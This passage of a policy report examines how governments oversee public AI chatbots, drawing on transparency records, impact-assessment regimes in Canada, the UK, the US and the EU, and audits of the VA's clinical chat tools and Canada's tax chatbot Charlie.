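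This reply is much stronger when a chatbot wrongly says that a treatment is covered than when it wrongly says that it isn't. In the second case, the legislature has already agreed to pay for the treatment. Suppose a chatbot answers 200,000 coverage questions a year and wrongly says "not covered" in 1% of them. If one in 20 of those patients misses a deadline as a result, 100 people lose out. At $3,000 per treatment, accepting their late claims would cost $300,000, which the programme would have owed them anyway.

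When an agency wrongly tells someone that a treatment is covered, the remedy should be more limited. The agency can refuse to pay for a treatment the law excludes and still waive any penalty or late fee that its answer caused. Similarly, the IRS announced in 2021 that taxpayers who reasonably relied in good faith on its published answers to common questions would generally not face penalties if those answers were wrong, though they would still owe the tax.

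A health authority could replace part of its chatbot's disclaimer with a commitment: "If you miss a deadline because this answer was wrong, we will treat your claim as on time." The authority would need the legal power to extend the deadline. It would also have to guard against people who deliberately lead the chatbot into a wrong answer, which it could do by asking for the saved conversation and checking that the person had described their situation honestly.

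## Who checks these chatbots, and what have auditors found?

A patient who saved her conversation can challenge the answer she got, but she can't learn from the saved copy how many other people got the same answer, or whether anyone tested the chatbot on questions like hers. Parliaments, auditors and regulators can ask for this information, though each has power over only some of the people involved.

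### Who has to explain what, and to whom?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an agency that publishes its test results but gives nobody a way to question them is open but not yet accountable.

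Suppose the wrong advice to delay a newborn's hepatitis B vaccine has reached hundreds of mothers.

| Actor | Main forum | What it can explain | Whom it can blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minister | Parliament | Why the service exists and what it costs | The agency, which ran it |
| Agency | The minister, auditors and courts | The source corpus, the system prompt and the tests | The supplier, whose search software missed a passage |
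| Supplier | The agency, through the contract | Retrieval and guardrails | The developer, which changed the model |
| Model developer | Its customers and some regulators | The model's training and known weaknesses | The supplier, which used a general-purpose model for health advice |

All the entries in the last column could be true at once. The committee that questions the minister may have no practical way to question the developer, which answers only to a customer, perhaps in confidence. The simplest fix is to make the agency answer publicly for the whole system and recover its losses from the supplier afterwards. The agency chose the other companies and could have insisted on audit rights in the contract.

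Responsibility can also be unclear within a government. In Britain, the Cabinet Office used to lead on AI in public services, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on wider AI policy. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, found that a draft strategy for public sector AI did not settle which department was responsible for it. Ministers have since moved the main teams into DSIT. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, welcomed the move in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) but doubted that DSIT had enough leverage over other departments.

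### What official assessments and records reveal

An impact assessment is a written study, completed before a system is deployed, of whom the system could harm and how its operator will prevent that harm. A transparency record is a public entry stating what a government algorithm does, who runs it and how they tested it. Whether a health chatbot needs either one depends on the country, and often on whether the chatbot counts as making decisions.

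Canada's federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision. Officials answer questions about the system's purpose, data and effects. Their answers place it on one of four levels, ranging from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement. The published result shows what harm officials expected, although they score their own project. A chatbot that only explains vaccines probably makes no administrative decision, and the federal rules don't apply to provincial services such as New Brunswick's Seamless Answers.

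The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires Britain's central government bodies to publish a record of any tool that interacts directly with the public, even if the tool makes no decisions. The policy gives a website chatbot as an example and includes pilots. The requirement applies to departments and the arm's-length bodies that serve the public, so a national service such as the triage tool in the NHS App should have a record. The standard is only recommended for the wider public sector, including a hospital trust that buys its own chatbot.

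DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the record for the chatbot on British government guidance, names the responsible director, the supplier (Anthropic) and the exact version of Claude. It also reports that staff finished a data protection assessment and two security reviews in September 2025. The team keeps questions and answers for 12 months, which would matter to a person deciding whether to type something private.

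The same record contains no accuracy figure. The team describes its testing methods and states that the chatbot beats "industry standards", but does not name those standards. Under "human review", the team writes that users can see the source pages and should check the answer against them, which leaves the review to the user. Under "appeals and review", it states that the tool makes no decisions. The record includes no procedure for disputing a wrong answer.

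The entry is also out of date. It has not been updated since 7 October 2025 and describes a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, who would then lose access. The Government Digital Service has been opening the chatbot to many more people since May 2026.

#### The American inventory and the "high-impact" label

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. According to Government Executive (2026), the health department listed 447 active uses for 2025, up from 271 a year earlier, and federal agencies as a whole classed 445 uses as "high-impact". America.gov opened too late to be included in the 2025 inventory.

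The "high-impact" label matters because it triggers minimum safeguards under M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, for example, health and safety. The agency must then test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, keep monitoring performance, train staff, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public.

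The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. That should cover a triage chatbot. But an agency can set the presumption aside by notifying its chief AI officer in writing that the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, as OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains for recruitment software. An agency could also argue, as it could under the EU's right to an explanation, that the parent, not the agency, acts on a chatbot's reply.

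By early April 2026, agencies had to bring high-impact uses into line with the safeguards or stop them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, and some removed the high-impact label. Those that removed it may have been correcting mistakes or avoiding the work of complying with the safeguards. Outsiders would need the written justifications to tell which.

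Some AI tools that the public encounters are missing from the health department's inventory. According to FedScoop, a government website promoting the department's dietary advice tells people to use AI for their health questions and links to Grok, but the inventory did not include this use. The department also listed no high-impact uses. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) doesn't require agencies to list off-the-shelf commercial products individually unless the use is high-impact. A person who follows the link gets a commercial chatbot's answer with the government's apparent approval, and no agency has accepted responsibility for testing it.

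#### Europe's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III. Each body must describe who will be affected, what could harm them, who will supervise the system and how people can complain. It must also send the results to the national market surveillance authority and register its use of the system in an EU database. If a public body used a chatbot to check whether people qualify for care, a patients' group could at least learn from the register that the system exists.

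None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties.

| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are talking to AI |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as judging eligibility for healthcare |
| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

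A chatbot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device won't need the rights assessment even after 2028.

The next table compares the four regimes. The first three rows assume that a national or federal body runs the chatbot.

| Chatbot | Canada's assessment | UK record | US high-impact rules | EU rights assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers general health questions | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | No |
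| Tells people whether they qualify for care | Probably, if officials rely on it | Yes | Arguable | Probably, from December 2027 |
| Sorts patients by urgency | Probably | Yes | Presumed | Probably, if it handles emergencies |
| Any of these, run by a region or hospital | No | Recommended only | No | The same as for a national body |

The service in the first row is the one most people are likely to use, and only the British rule clearly covers it. That rule requires the operator to describe the chatbot, so an operator could comply fully while running an inaccurate one.

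### Veterans Affairs: tools for staff, with no way to trace errors

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. Its staff may use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. Patients do not use these tools. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, warned of "a potential patient safety risk" in a memorandum of 15 January 2026, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Task & Purpose reported that the memorandum was two pages long and described no case of harm.

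The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Inspectors read policies, messages and minutes, interviewed officials, and examined 135 instructions that staff had written for the tools and shared in an internal app. They classed 79 of the instructions as clinical, including 56 for writing notes about patients and 17 for summarising care.

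The inspectors did not measure how often the tools made mistakes. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, which found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, with 44% of it serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected it. If that rate applies to each sentence, a 20-sentence note has about a 12% chance of containing at least one serious invention (1 − 0.9934^20). The VA's rate could be higher or lower, because nobody at the department was checking the instructions that staff wrote.

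The most useful finding for other health services is that the VA classified its AI tools differently even though staff used them for much the same work. It classed Ambient AI Scribe, a tool it was piloting to listen to appointments and draft notes, as high-impact and applied the safeguards. It did not class the chat tools that way, and officials compared them to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can end up in a medical record. An agency that classifies AI by product name will miss uses like this one, and a public chatbot that moves from giving general information to triage would raise the same problem.

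The inspectors then searched the system in which staff report errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This does not show that the tools were safe, because the form had no category for AI and the department could not tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. A manager who reported a wrong dose would probably have filed it under medication. The VA's patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but nobody had made a formal decision. The two offices that promoted the tools had not coordinated with the centre before introducing them.

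In response to the January warning, officials gave the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre now plans to add the missing category. The department accepted two of the three June recommendations and agreed with the third "in principle". It aims to complete all three by April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning.

A clinician who reads a draft note can catch an invented allergy, but no clinician checks a public chatbot's answer before someone reads it at home. A health authority that can't trace errors in a public chatbot is therefore in a worse position than the VA.

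### Canada's tax chatbot: two right answers out of six

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered questions about tax, not health, but its audit is one of the few in which official auditors tested a chatbot's answers. Charlie got two of their six questions right, while other AI tools on the public web got five right. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reported that Charlie had cost more than C$18 million since 2018 and had received over 18 million questions, so each question cost about a dollar.

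Six questions is a small sample. The agency's own testers at one stage found that Charlie was right 70% of the time, and a chatbot that accurate would still get two or fewer of six random questions right about 7% of the time. But these questions weren't random. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told MPs that Charlie held only general information about personal income tax and struggled when her team asked about business taxes, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*. The result is therefore better evidence of a gap in Charlie's material than of its accuracy. Charlie was also an older, rule-based system that did not compose its own answers, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025).

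The auditors also tested the Canada Revenue Agency's human staff by making 167 calls between February and May 2025. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives the share of accurate answers to general questions.

| Subject | Accurate | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

Callers waited more than half an hour, on average, for these answers. Accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score, so managers gave agents little reason to answer correctly.

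Charlie and the agents answered different sets of questions, so their scores don't show which was better. But the scores do show why an audit of a chatbot should also test the service it might replace. Telling people to phone instead, based only on Charlie's "two out of six", could have been bad advice on individual taxes. An auditor of a health chatbot could present the same invented cases to the chatbot and the nurses' telephone line, then have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which service gave them.

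In November 2025, a month after the audit appeared, the agency upgraded Charlie to a generative chatbot. The agency reported that the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before release. It also told Parliament that it could not determine exactly how many real questions the new version had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require this, but if accuracy is near 90%, grading 400 random answers would usually estimate it to within three percentage points.

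MP Anthony Housefather asked whether the agency should repair Charlie or scrap it. Hogan replied that this was "a management decision". Her recommendations covered the accuracy and speed of the agency's answers in general. There is a good reason for this limit, since an auditor who designed the chatbot's repairs would later have to audit her own advice. But it leaves managers, and the MPs who question them, to work out what to do about the findings.

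### Britain's missing records

The Public Accounts Committee examined whether departments were publishing the transparency records required of them. It questioned senior officials, took written evidence and drew on a National Audit Office survey. Computer Weekly reported that, in March 2024, only eight of the 32 bodies that answered a question about the transparency standard said they always or usually complied. The public website held seven records at that time and 33 by January 2025. The committee concluded that slow progress was putting public trust at risk and asked DSIT to report back on compliance within six months.

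Publication then sped up. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* puts the total at over 70 records by May 2025. It also reports that by the end of the year, departments had published records for every tool they had identified as of March 2025. That excludes arm's-length bodies, which include many national health services. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

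These numbers can't show how many records are still missing, because nobody knows how many tools there are. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). Three months earlier, he had put the number of published records at "over 36" (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*), about half the total that his own department's digital service gave for May 2025. MPs have a hard time judging progress from his answers when the figures are this out of date.

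The standard is also a policy, not a law. Murray explained that a team has to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a new tool. In practice the control is looser, because under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a team that answers "no" must explain why but does not automatically lose its funding. Commercial secrecy is another possible gap, because the scope policy lets a body leave out sensitive details. The policy does warn against using this exemption too broadly, and it tells buyers to make the expected level of openness clear to suppliers from the start.

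### What can each overseer compel?

Powers vary between countries. The table gives the rough position in Britain.

| Overseer | What it can demand | What it can order | Limit for a health chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical regulator | Safety information from the manufacturer | Changes, a recall or an end to supply | Has little power over software that is not a device |
| Data protection regulator | Documents and access to systems | An end to unlawful processing, and fines | Wrong advice may involve no personal data |
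| Ombudsman | Evidence from the health service | Nothing, but can recommend a remedy | Normally needs a complaint |
| Audit office | Documents and explanations from public bodies | Nothing, but reports to Parliament | May not reach the developer's records |
| Court | Evidence from the parties | Compensation or a fresh decision | Somebody has to sue |
| Press | Only what freedom of information law gives anyone | Nothing | Cannot see the logs |

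An anonymous chatbot that gives general health information is the hardest kind for regulators, auditors or journalists to stop. It may fall outside device law, and if it stores nothing about its users, the data protection regulator has little to investigate. Oversight then falls mainly to auditors and journalists, who can expose a fault but can't order anyone to fix it. Exposure alone can be slow to bring change, as it was with New York's MyCity chatbot.

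Legislators could close much of this gap without creating a new regulator. They could give an existing health inspectorate the power to demand logs and test access for any official health chatbot, and to suspend its answers on a topic while the operator corrects them. Inspectors might be more willing to suspend one topic than to close the whole service, because it would do less damage.

### Does oversight slow useful services?

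A VA official told the inspectors that the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That fits part of M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. The VA's experience gives some support to the idea that such requirements slow agencies down. Ambient AI Scribe, which had safeguards, was still in a pilot when staff could already use the chat tools, which lacked them. The difference could have other causes, such as the work of fitting a recording tool into appointments.

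The audits found many missing checks but reported no case of a check blocking a useful service. Some of the missing checks would have taken little effort. The VA needed to add a category to a form. The Canada Revenue Agency could have tested Charlie with a few business questions in an afternoon, at any time in the five years before the auditors did. GOV.UK Chat's team published its transparency record seven months before the public launch, and nothing suggests that writing it delayed anyone. But auditors look for missing safeguards and rarely count the people who waited for a service, so their reports can't settle whether checks block or delay useful services.

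Delaying a chatbot's launch for more testing can leave people without care. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot would answer 10,000 questions a day and 2% of the answers would get someone care they would otherwise have missed. An extra month of testing would leave 6,000 people without that care. If the testing halves a serious error rate of 0.5%, it spares 25 people a day from a serious error once the chatbot launches. If an error does as much harm as a good answer does good, the chatbot must run for 240 days before the testing has prevented as much harm as the delay caused. If an error is ten times as harmful, it must run for 24 days. A month of testing is therefore easy to justify for a triage tool that will run for years, but harder to justify for a three-month pilot that only lists clinic opening hours.

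An authority can avoid some of this delay by opening the chatbot to a small group while testing continues. It can also match the checks to the risk. Every official health chatbot could have a current public record with its error rate and a way to report wrong answers, while only those that sort patients or judge eligibility would need a full impact assessment. The basic duties should apply to any chatbot that answers the public's health questions, whatever label the agency gives it. In the United States, the duties for high-impact AI all depend on a label that agencies assign themselves, and removing the label can be easier than carrying out the duties.
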